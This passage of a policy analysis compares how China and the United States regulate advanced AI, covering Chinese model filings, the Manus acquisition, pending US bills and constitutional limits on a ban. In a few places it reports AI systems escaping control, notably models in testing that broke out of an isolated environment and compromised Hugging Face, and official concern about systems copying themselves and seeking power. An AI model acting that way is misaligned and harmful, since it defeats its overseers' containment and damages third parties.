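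Officials also can't use the registry to find out which models exist. In May 2024 the technology news site 36Kr counted 305 Chinese models, of which about 45% had completed a filing. Bit Wise points out that academic institutions had developed 60 of them and may never have meant to put them online.

Officials enforce the rules on services offered to the public. In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign with unfiled models among its first targets. According to Mondaq, officials dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and agents in the first phase for violations of various kinds. A company that downloads an unfiled open-weight model and offers it to the public from its own servers must also file, but a person who runs the same model privately does not have to.

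Other Chinese rules do little to close the gap. In October 2025, the legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. According to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, the article supports AI development and stresses ethics and risk monitoring. Regulators can cite it when they write stricter rules, but it does not ban any kind of system. The measures on human-like AI, in force since July 2026, govern services that imitate human interaction. They are the latest in a series of rules on particular applications that the law firm Han Kun traces back to 2022 in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026). The CAC accepted one filing for such a service in September and October.

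Draft rules on research ethics come closer to regulating development itself. In August 2025 the industry ministry and other agencies proposed that certain AI projects should pass a review by outside experts after their first ethics review. The list of such projects includes research and development on highly autonomous decision-making systems, and the agencies can change it as they see fit. Reviewers could hold up a project before it starts, which the CAC cannot do. But experts would judge projects one at a time, and the draft is written on the assumption that most will go ahead.

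### Manus and the companies that leave

The Chinese startup Butterfly Effect built Manus, an AI agent for tasks such as market research and coding. In May 2025, the American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the startup. In July, Butterfly Effect closed its Chinese offices and dismissed dozens of employees. It then moved to Singapore without asking Chinese regulators, according to people cited in Business Standard's *China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. The move let it avoid American limits on investment in Chinese AI and, apparently, Chinese limits on sending technology and capital abroad.

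In December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying the AI startup Manus for more than $2 billion. China's commerce ministry opened an investigation in January. The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* reports that the antitrust authority and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which plans the economy, also examined the deal. In March regulators summoned two of Manus's founders, chief executive Xiao Hong and chief scientist Ji Yichao, to Beijing and then barred them from leaving China. In April the NDRC's foreign investment review office announced, without naming Meta, that it would "prohibit foreign investment in Manus" and told the parties to withdraw from the deal.

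Many observers doubted that the order would work. The company was in Singapore, its staff had moved into Meta's offices there, and Meta had already built the technology into some of its products. According to The Decoder, a person briefed on the NDRC's thinking told the *Financial Times* that a finished deal is hard to undo, and that the order was mainly a warning to others and a source of leverage before a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump.

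The parties complied anyway. By June Meta had cut its operational and data links with Manus, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026). *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reports that on 11 August Manus announced it was becoming independent again to satisfy regulators "in specific parts of the world".

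Beijing's claim over Manus, a Singaporean company, seems to have rested on where its technology was developed. IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* explains that the authorities treat intellectual property as Chinese if people in China developed it, even if the holding company is elsewhere. It cites a *New York Times* report that Manus still had development teams in Beijing and Wuhan when Meta bought it, which is hard to reconcile with the closure of its Chinese offices five months earlier. If those offices had fully closed, Beijing was claiming authority over a company because it used to operate in China. Carl Li, a partner at Zhong Lun, concluded that regulators might also consider the founders' nationality, the company's past operations in China and its data flows. Few companies with Chinese founders could be sure that these criteria excluded them.

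Whether Beijing could do the same to another company depends partly on who is within its reach. Xiao and Ji came when regulators summoned them, and Beijing could then keep them in China. A founder who stayed abroad, with no family or property in China, would be harder to press. The order also changed only who owned Manus, which went on developing agents and promised its users new features. Meta's engineers keep whatever they learned in the months before the separation. A Chinese ban on development would have to stop people from working in another country, and nothing in the case suggests that Beijing can do that.

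Since then the government has tried to act earlier. IBTimes UK describes directives that require official approval before leading AI companies, including Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance, accept American capital. ChinaTalk interprets the foreign-control clause in Announcement No. 48 as a way to require an export licence for a sale like that of Manus, even after a company has moved its registration.

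Officials also exert control over AI companies' staff. The Carnegie Endowment paper cites reports that Zhejiang province screened investors before they could meet DeepSeek's managers and told recruiters not to approach its staff. Some employees reportedly handed in their passports. These measures protect Chinese technology from foreigners, but the government could also use its knowledge of who the important researchers are and where they live to halt their work. Companies also cooperate quickly. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed the new registration within a week of Announcement No. 48, according to a state broadcaster's account quoted in ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*.

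### Loss of control in official documents

Chinese officials have written a good deal about AI that escapes human control, most fully in the AI Safety Governance Framework. Two bodies under the CAC, a standards committee and the national computer emergency centre, published it in 2024. Version 2.0 followed in September 2025, with contributions from experts at leading laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). It added coverage of the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a scheme for grading risks. It also covers the risk that an advanced system could acquire resources, copy itself and seek power, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*. The framework is not binding, but Sheehan and Singer think it may indicate what later standards will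 contain.

Some of its concerns have since moved into policy. In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and told developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that break out of test environments and attack real systems.

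On 3 November Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC announced faster work on legislation and on safety standards covering AI models from development to operation. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI* reports that the rules would also cover data and computing power, and require developers to disclose risks, incidents and security flaws. This could become China's first general regulation of AI before release. But Wang promised transition periods, regulatory trials in which companies may make mistakes, and continued support for open development until 2030. He did not name a result that would require a developer to stop.

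None of these texts limits how much compute a developer may use in training, and none prohibits general or superhuman AI. When officials describe loss of control, they ask for better monitoring and better ways to slow or stop AI systems. They seem to regard loss of control as an engineering problem that competent developers and regulators can manage.

### The policy of growth

Beijing meanwhile spends heavily to promote the same technology. The outline of the five-year plan for 2026–2030 calls for full implementation of "AI Plus", a programme to spread AI through the economy, according to People's Daily Online's *Chinese authorities unveil roadmap for AI metrology capacity building* (2026). In guidelines issued in October 2026, the Party and the cabinet promised more computing power and breakthroughs in core technology. The Standard's *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check*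 reports that they also called for AI to remain "safe, reliable and controllable" and threatened to hold officials responsible for large losses from blind investment. The threat concerns wasted money, and it suggests that local officials are willing to invest.

By the industry ministry's count, China had 2,592 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity at the end of September 2026, 146% more than a year earlier, according to ITHome's *工信部：我国已建成 5G 基站 525.4 万座，千兆光网 10G PON 端口达 3340 万个* (2026). One EFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations per second. A developer with a hundredth of that capacity, using it at 40% efficiency, would reach the compute threshold in the export draft after

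10²⁶ ÷ (0.01 × 0.4 × 2.592 × 10²¹) ≈ 9.6 × 10⁶ seconds,

or about 112 days. In practice it would probably take longer, since the ministry's total adds together chips of different kinds in many places, and it may count less precise arithmetic than training needs. Still, the state is helping to build the capacity for larger training runs while it has no rule that limits them.

Cities add their own incentives. Shanghai offers companies vouchers for rented computing power, the use of other firms' models, and training data. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's notice, *上海市经济信息化委关于组织 2026 年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026), lists the development of large models among the purposes. Beijing's municipal government presents its model filings as a success, reporting in *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity and Industrial* (2026) that the city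 has more than 200 filed models, 30% of the national total.

### Whether a ban would be easier in Beijing

There is some truth in the common assumption that China could ban strong AI more easily than the United States because its leaders need not win over a legislature or fear the courts. The Sanders-Casar bill has to pass Congress, and companies could then challenge it in court. In China, the CAC turned a simple registration into something like a licence without changing the text of the rule, and one lawyer told Bit Wise that the practice had started first and formal law might follow. Between 2020 and 2022, according to the Carnegie Endowment paper, regulators stopped Ant Group's stock-market listing, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and ruined a private tutoring industry worth tens of billions of dollars. They also ordered bitcoin miners to shut down in 2021. If the leadership told a dozen large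 developers to stop training above some limit, most would probably obey within days.

Singer and Sheehan's account of Chinese policy explains why the order may never come. China's leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and loosen it for the sake of growth when they feel behind. From 2017 to early 2020 they invested heavily and regulated little. The crackdown followed at a time when Chinese companies led in face recognition and the economy seemed strong enough to withstand it. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 ended that confidence, in a year when growth fell to 3.1%. The CAC's first draft of the generative AI measures, in April 2023, would have required all training data and answers to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. Scholars objected in public, Baidu and others lobbied quietly, and the final version was much milder. The NDRC gained influence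 as the CAC lost it. A legal scholar, Zhang Linghan, summed up the mood with a phrase from Party circles, that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security.

On this account, Beijing is least likely to ban strong AI when it is behind the United States, which is also when it might gain most from a halt on both sides. Singer and Sheehan add that since DeepSeek's success in early 2025, confidence has returned while the economy has stayed weak. Their theory rests on very few turns of the cycle, and in the earlier ones confidence and growth moved together, so it is unclear which mattered more. Events since their paper don't fit a simple alternation between loosening and tightening very well. In 2026 Beijing undid the Manus sale, removed thousands of AI products from the market and drafted export controls, while expanding computing capacity and subsidies. It seems able to tighten control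 over AI's ownership and output without slowing its development.

For the same reason, the crackdown is weaker evidence than it looks. Leaders then believed that strict rules would not hold the technology back much. A ban on strong AI would deliberately hold back a field that the five-year plan depends on. The tutoring companies had no comparable place in the state's plans.

Local governments would also be an obstacle. *China’s AI Landscape*, an analysis of the filing records, concludes that private companies lead development and that cities compete for them with public money. Singer and Sheehan describe the same competition after the national AI plan of 2017 and again after DeepSeek's success, and note that Liaoning province wants an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. The provincial offices that test models for the CAC are in places that gain from having more models. Officials who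 had paid for a data center might well be slow to report what was running in it. Central inspectors could overcome this at the largest sites, but they would face resistance from the people who know those sites best.

A Chinese ban would also have to apply to the state itself. State-owned companies such as China Telecom train models, and the present rules exempt work that stays inside an institution. A ban on private developers alone might move the research into state laboratories, where foreigners could see even less of it. The leadership can also issue a ban without a vote or a court case, and can withdraw it just as quietly. That might suit a government that wants to be free to change course, but it gives an American president little reason to rely on a Chinese ban.

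## United States law and bills

An American ban on strong AI would have to come from Congress, but no federal statute limits how capable an AI system may be or how much compute a developer may use to train it. California requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but doesn't restrict what they can build. Members of Congress have proposed stricter measures, ranging from mandatory testing to a ban backed by long prison sentences.

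### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The permanent ban in the Sanders-Casar bill covers anyone who develops or deploys superintelligence, according to the sponsors' press release of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* also lists acquiring and distributing it. If the ban covers these acts, it would also apply to a company that buys or steals a superintelligent model and a person who posts its weights online.

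The bill's separate ban on systems with "precursor characteristics" could matter sooner. Casar says in the release that the bill would immediately halt AI's capacity to develop biochemical weapons, or to develop new AI in place of humans. The sponsors also say in the release that existing models can already hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research to build smarter AI. If they are right, some current products would have forbidden abilities on the day the bill became law. Their developers would presumably have to remove these abilities, and the new department's tasks include supervising such removals. Stan gives a milder account, in which a system's ability to change its own functions is a warning sign that officials would watch for while the developer went on working.

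The Department of Artificial Intelligence would have a seat in the cabinet and a board of scientific advisers. A company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from it, according to Stan. Roll Call reports that companies would submit a plan before development and get final approval before public deployment. According to Tom's Guide, the department could inspect powerful models and order a company to disconnect a dangerous one from the internet, modify it or disable it. The review of plans is the most important of these powers for a ban because it comes before the model exists.

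Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty that the sponsors compare with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to Tom's Guide, it would apply to certain company decision-makers, and to people outside any company, who violate the law recklessly. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means that someone knew of a substantial risk and ignored it. A prosecutor would have to prove only that an executive knew the next model might well reach the banned level of capability and went ahead, not that she wanted to build superintelligence. This standard suits a ban based on capability, since nobody can be certain beforehand what a model will be able to do. It also gives executives a reason to avoid learning how capable a model might be. Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but the prosecutor must then show that the executive suspected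 the danger and avoided finding out.

Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. The government could also seize intellectual property and assets connected with the violation. Losing the department's charter would have much the same effect as dissolution for a company that only develops AI, but a very different effect for Google or Microsoft. Dissolving either of them over an offence in one division would shut down services that billions of people use, and officials might well be reluctant to do it. Executives who expected that reluctance would have more to fear from prison and the seizure of their models.

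The bill would also make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban through international agreements, coordination with allies, and export controls. The new department would work on the agreements with the State Department. The domestic ban and pause would not depend on any of these agreements, which some critics in the technology industry object to. Congress also cannot force a president to conclude a treaty, so a president who disliked the policy could hold a few meetings and report that other countries had refused.

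### The reach of the pause

The pause would begin immediately. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about twice the threshold of 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, and that the largest known Chinese training runs are about the same size. An American company therefore could not legally repeat a training run from more than three years earlier.

Such a run is no longer expensive. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip introduced in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the format usual for training. If developers get 40% of that in practice, a run at the threshold takes

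10²⁵ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds,

or about 7 million chip-hours. That is 29 days on 10,000 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour it costs about $14 million, which many startups and some universities could raise. Inspectors would therefore have to look well beyond the handful of companies at the frontier. At ten times the threshold, where S. 2938 begins, the same calculation gives $140 million and a much shorter list of suspects.

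Tom's Guide expects that the bill would not automatically prohibit existing chatbots, but it is unclear how much work companies could still do on them. Developers often improve a finished model with further training. If that training counted as developing an advanced system, the pause would stop it for nearly every leading product. Otherwise, companies could keep making their models more capable throughout the pause.

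The new department could not quickly hire a full staff and write clear rules, the two conditions for ending the pause. The Department of Homeland Security took over most of its agencies about three months after President Bush signed the law creating it in November 2002, but those agencies already had employees and regulations. An AI department would have to hire specialists who could earn far more from the companies they would regulate, and federal agencies often need more than a year to write a major rule. The length of the pause would depend at least as much on the people in charge as on the wording of the law. A Senate that refused to confirm the department's head, or a Congress that refused to fund it, could prolong the pause indefinitely. A president who wanted to end it could fill the posts fast and issue minimal rules.

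### Bills on testing, construction and shutdown

S. 2938, the bill by Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, is much less restrictive. The Department of Energy would start a testing programme within 90 days, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. Developers would have to take part before deploying an advanced system, and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a year of minimum fines would be less than 2% of revenue, so the deterrent would depend on how far above the minimum a court would go.

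The programme is also supposed to prepare for stronger measures. The text on congress.wiki calls for options to prevent or manage superintelligence if it seems likely to arise, "including potential nationalization". Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a detailed recommendation for permanent oversight. According to LegisLetter, the plan must propose continuous monitoring of hardware and cloud computing. Even if Congress rejected every option, the government would learn which companies were training the largest models and what those models could do, information it would need to enforce a ban.

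Sanders had already tried to slow AI by introducing the U.S. Senate's *S. 4214* (2026) on 25 March 2026. The bill would impose a moratorium on new data centers until Congress passes a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. According to LegisLetter's *S. 4214*, it would also stop upgrades to existing AI data centers. The definition of an AI data center covers sites used for AI at scale, as well as sites above 20 megawatts that either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to one server rack or use advanced liquid cooling.

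A 20-megawatt site can already train a large model. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so the site can run about 14,000 of them. At 40% efficiency, they would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 20 days and 10²⁶ in just under seven months. S. 4214 would therefore keep companies from building new sites capable of a run that the Sanders-Casar bill would pause, but it would let them use the sites they have. This would slow the growth of training runs without ending them. S. 4214 would be easy to enforce because a local official can see a construction site.

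The incidents of July 2026 led to another proposal. OpenAI disclosed that models being tested had broken out of an isolated environment and compromised the AI company Hugging Face, as MeriTalk describes. Days later Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. After consulting the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the Department of Homeland Security could order emergency action against a system that might cause catastrophic harm. These measures could work for a model on the developer's own servers, but not for downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

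| Bill | Introduced | What it applies to | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 23 September 2026 | Superintelligence and its precursors; for the pause, training of 10²⁵ operations or more | Permanent ban, temporary pause, then approval of each system |
| S. 2938 | 29 September 2025 | Training above 10²⁶ operations | Compulsory testing before deployment |
| S. 4214 | 25 March 2026 | AI data centers | No construction or upgrades until Congress legislates |
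| AI Kill Switch Act | July 2026 | The most advanced systems | Emergency orders to slow, suspend or shut down a model |

### Prospects after the midterm elections

None of these bills has become law, and all of them will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Roll Call reported that the Sanders-Casar proposal had no number on the day it was introduced. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* lists it as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, both in committee. To pursue it in the next Congress, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it under new numbers.

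They may then have a friendlier Congress. Landes reports that Democrats captured both chambers in the November midterms and that Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, has since called for the pause, the new agency and the ban. According to Common Dreams, Sanders and Casar said before the election that the bill should be a top priority if Democrats won. The new majorities can schedule hearings and votes that Republican leaders would not.

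They still can't pass a ban by themselves. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and the president, who has promised to encourage superintelligence, can veto any bill that passes. Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. Landes adds that Democrats may not all support a law with 20-year prison sentences. Unless Trump changes his mind or many Republicans break with him, the ban has little chance of becoming law before a new president takes office in January 2029.

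The milder bills have better prospects because they already have sponsors from both parties. In September, ten House members from both parties urged House leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Congress could also attach a testing requirement to a defence or spending bill, which is harder for a president to veto. As for the moratorium, Landes counts about 45 local ballot measures on data centers in the midterms, and about 33 restrictive ones passed. Voters were mainly worried about electricity bills and noise, so their votes do not show support for a ban on AI. But towns can stop construction without S. 4214 by refusing permits.

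### What a president can do alone

Trump has so far asked for cooperation. In June 2026 he signed an executive order that created a voluntary process for frontier developers to share models with the government before public release, according to ExecutiveGov. Developers can legally decline to take part, and those that do take part can release their models even if officials object. The White House Accord of 29 September is also voluntary. The law firm Arnold & Porter points out that such commitments can gradually shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. A court might then hold a developer liable for harm because it skipped precautions that its competitors took.

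A president would need a statute to ban a kind of AI by decree. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court stopped him because Congress had not authorised it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court refused to let an agency claim a power of great economic and political importance based on an old and unclear provision. An order to halt frontier training would probably meet the same objection.

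Existing statutes give the government partial powers over AI. President Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make developers report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The government can also refuse to buy a model, and it can restrict exports. Export rules count the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. A strict control on such releases could disrupt American laboratories that employ many foreign researchers, though it would not limit what citizens could train.

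### The control on closed model weights

The Biden administration came closest to regulating the models themselves in its last days in office. In January 2025 the Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion rule, which mainly covered exports of AI chips. The rule also added the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to the list of controlled goods and technology, under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. Exporters would need a licence to send these weights to most destinations, with an exception that favoured companies from 18 close allies. In some cases the rule also covered weights that a foreign developer had trained abroad on advanced chips made with American technology.

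The department left published weights out of the control because it judged that, for the time being, the economic and social benefits of open models outweighed the risks. It also left out any closed model less capable than the best open-weight model, since a foreign buyer could download the better one. The control would therefore have weakened each time anyone, including a developer in China, published a stronger open-weight model.

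Under the American rule, as under China's draft, a company could have published its weights more easily than it could have sold them to one foreign customer. American officials accepted this openly, while China's ministries would at least receive an application first. Closed developers earn their money by keeping their weights private, so few would have published them to avoid needing a licence. The exclusion mattered more for companies that already favoured open release, because the rule let them continue.

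The control was never really tested, because on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Commerce Department, now under Trump, announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The department argued that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with countries it placed in a lower tier. The new administration had abandoned a control on model weights within four months of its predecessor creating it, and neither step involved a vote in Congress. A company planning a training run years ahead would have little reason to rely on such a rule, and a foreign government would have even less. The separate rules on chips lasted longer.

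### Attempts to bar Chinese models

American politicians have been more willing to restrict Chinese AI than American AI. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 alarmed officials in Washington, and within weeks the Navy, NASA and several states told staff not to use its app on official devices. These restrictions are easy to defend in court because a government may choose its own software, and fairly easy to enforce because it manages the devices.

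Hawley's far broader Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act (S. 321), introduced on 29 January 2025, would prohibit imports of AI technology and intellectual property developed in China, as well as exports to China. It would also bar Americans from much joint research with Chinese institutions. Its penalties are those of the export-control statute, which punishes wilful violations with up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Someone who downloaded DeepSeek's weights after the ban took effect could therefore face the same maximum prison sentence that the Sanders-Casar bill sets for building a superintelligence. Hawley's bill went to committee and will also lapse in January.

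An import ban is easiest to apply to a Chinese company's own app or API. It is harder to apply to model weights that are already in the United States. Microsoft and Amazon began offering DeepSeek's R1 model on their American servers within days of its release. Customers who use it there import nothing and need not send data to China. To stop the model's use, the law would have to ban possession of the copies already in the country, including versions that American programmers have altered and renamed. Prosecutors would then have to prove where a model's weights came from.

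An executive order from Trump's first term already lets the Commerce Department prohibit transactions in information technology from countries it regards as adversaries. In 2024 the department used this power to ban American sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, and it could try to do the same to a Chinese chatbot. But the emergency-powers statute behind the order does not let a president regulate the import of "informational materials", and no court has decided whether model weights count as such. In 2020 federal judges blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok partly because of that exception. In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. A ban on a Chinese model would therefore be safer from legal challenge if Congress passed a new statute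 for it.

Users could still object that the Constitution protects what they read as well as what they say. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Banning a Chinese model because of its political answers would resemble that law, while banning it because it sends data to Beijing or helps hackers would be closer to the TikTok law.

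### Computer code and free speech

Congress has broad power to regulate the AI industry. The Constitution lets it regulate commerce between the states, and in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) the Supreme Court held that this power covers even marijuana that patients grow at home for their own use, because home growing affects a national market. Private AI training on rented chips would be easier to regulate under this power. Opponents of a ban would rely instead on the rights of developers and users, above all the First Amendment right to free speech.

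Courts first had to decide whether computer code is speech when people challenged export controls on encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, but officials told him he needed a licence. In 1999 two of three judges on a federal appeals court ruled for him. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the form in which people write programs, to express scientific ideas to one another, and that the licensing rules let officials suppress that expression in advance without firm time limits or adequate court review. The court then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place. *Bernstein* is therefore not binding precedent, although defenders of open models often cite it.

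In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged export rules that restricted him from posting encryption code on his course website. The federal appeals court for his region held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that code also performs functions, which the government may have good reasons to regulate, including national security. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

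A year later, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* showed that courts can uphold a ban on publishing code even when the code counts as speech. The magazine publisher Eric Corley had posted a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. The appeals court in New York accepted that the program was speech, even as object code, the form that a machine runs and people can hardly read. But it upheld an order forbidding Corley to post the program or link to it. The judges said Congress had targeted what the program did to a DVD, not any idea it expressed. They also considered how quickly and widely such a program can spread online.

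These cases don't clearly cover model weights. The *Bernstein* judges protected source code because programmers read it and learn from it, and they expressly left object code aside. Nobody reads billions of weights that way or writes them one by one. Developers can answer that researchers share weights so that others can study, test and build on their results, and that *Corley* protected code which people can barely read. If a court accepted this argument, it would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, the test used in *Corley*. The government would then have to show that the rule serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and doesn't restrict much more speech than that interest requires.

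The outcome may depend on which act the law forbids. Developers would have their best argument against a ban on release, which most resembles the rules in *Bernstein* and *Corley*. Training looks more like running a factory. A developer could reply that a model needs training as a newspaper needs ink, and that the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on ink and paper in 1983. But that tax applied only to the press, and only to larger publications, whereas a compute threshold applies to a model of protein structures as much as to a chatbot. Courts also have not settled whether a chatbot's answers are speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that they are.

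Courts tend to defer to Congress on national security. In the TikTok case, the Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied but still upheld the law unanimously, giving weight to Congress's judgement about a danger that had not yet fully materialised. The escapes of July 2026 would give the government better evidence of danger than it had in that case. But that evidence concerns recent frontier models, and the public has used models of GPT-4's size since 2023 without a catastrophe. A pause at 10²⁵ operations would therefore be harder to defend than one with a higher threshold, because a challenger could argue that it restricts far more than it needs to.

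When officials must approve speech in advance, the Supreme Court generally requires clear standards, and for censorship of content it also requires short deadlines and prompt review by a judge. If the approval system let a department leave an application to publish weights unanswered for years, it would be open to the objection that succeeded in *Bernstein*. Congress could reduce this risk by adding a few sentences that set a deadline and a right of appeal.

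### Vague definitions and property rights

A criminal law also violates the constitutional right to due process if ordinary people cannot understand what it forbids, or if it lets police and prosecutors decide for themselves what counts. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law because judges had to imagine the ordinary case of a crime and then guess whether it was risky enough. Under the Sanders-Casar definition, a jury might similarly have to decide whether a system exceeds human performance across "most domains" without a list of those domains, or whether a system that has never tried to disempower humanity could do so.

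Supporters have several replies. The Court tolerates more vagueness when prosecutors must prove a guilty state of mind, and the bill apparently requires recklessness. The pause is defined by a number, so it is much less open to the charge of vagueness. Congress may also let officials fill in part of a criminal law. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Court upheld the attorney general's power to temporarily add new drugs to the banned list. The new department could publish the tests and scores that mark a system as superintelligent. But Congress would have to grant that power expressly, because since a 2024 decision courts no longer defer to an agency merely because a statute is unclear.

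Owners could also demand compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. A developer may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model that an official orders it to destroy. The precedents mostly favour the government as long as it bans a danger and does not keep the property for itself. In 1887 the Supreme Court refused compensation to a brewer whose brewery lost most of its value when Kansas prohibited alcohol. In 2020 a federal appeals court rejected a similar claim from owners of rapid-fire gun attachments that Maryland had outlawed, even though the owners could no longer keep them. A ban on future superintelligence would be easier to defend against such claims, since nobody owns a superintelligence yet and data centers built to train one would remain useful for other work.

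The demand for information in S. 2938 raises a separate question about compensation, because trade secrets are property too. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a pesticide maker was not owed compensation for the government's use of its test data if it had submitted the data knowing the rules, in exchange for permission to sell. A developer that handed over its weights in order to deploy a model would be in much the same position. But under nationalisation, the most drastic option that S. 2938 mentions, the government would keep and run the models, and it would almost certainly owe the owners their market value, which could be hundreds of billions of dollars.

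## What governments, companies and the public say

In late 2026, neither Donald Trump nor Xi Jinping was asking for a ban on strong AI. Their public statements are evidence of what they want, but are little help in judging whether inspectors could enforce a ban, and are an uncertain guide to what either man would do after a serious accident. Leaders also make statements to bargain with each other or to please people at home. When a leader's words and actions differ, the actions usually deserve more weight because acting requires more sacrifice than speaking.

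### Trump's case against slowing down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay asking AI companies to slow down. Reporters asked Trump about the idea the next day at his golf resort in Ireland. He agreed that AI needed some regulation, without giving an example, but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who he said were predicting things that would not happen (ABC News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). On 14 September he called the fears "a hoax" in a live phone call with Jensen Huang, then the head of the chip company Nvidia. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) also quotes a post in which Trump wrote that the only safeguard the country needs is a strong and smart president.

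His main reason is China. He told the reporters in Ireland that the United States is ahead and that he wants to keep it that way because "whoever wins with AI wins". He also suggested that winning would help the country deal with the risks. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, accepts the need for "some guardrails" but thinks that losing the American lead would threaten national security. This is a serious objection to a ban in the United States alone, but a much weaker one to a halt in both countries, because neither would fall behind unless the other could cheat without being noticed.

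Trump also cites economic growth. On 19 November he told the leaders of APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific economies, that the technology was "unleashing extraordinary prosperity" around the world, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. He did not want to do anything that could destroy the technology's potential, according to the news agency Interfax-Ukraine. Much of that growth could come from systems well short of superintelligence, so this is a stronger argument against a broad pause on training than against a ban on superintelligence.

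Finally, Trump and his allies distrust the people asking for rules. Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI adviser, suspects "regulatory capture", in which established companies obtain rules that hold back newer rivals. These suspicions don't fit together well, since the same rules can hardly both ruin Anthropic and protect it. Sacks makes a better point when he says that a company frightened by its own unreleased models can slow down without anyone's permission. He adds that such a company has a selfish reason to be careful, because it would face heavy liability if its product enabled a damaging cyberattack. Amodei replies that one company acting alone would not be enough, because the others would carry on.

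In June, however, the White House had banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for a couple of weeks, Garekar reports, because officials feared that users could get around the safeguards against hacking. It used export-control law because it had no statute on AI safety. The administration is evidently willing to block a particular model that it considers an immediate security threat, whatever the president thinks of regulation in general. But export-control law gave officials no power to stop Anthropic from training a stronger model.

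### From the White House Accord to the Shenzhen speech

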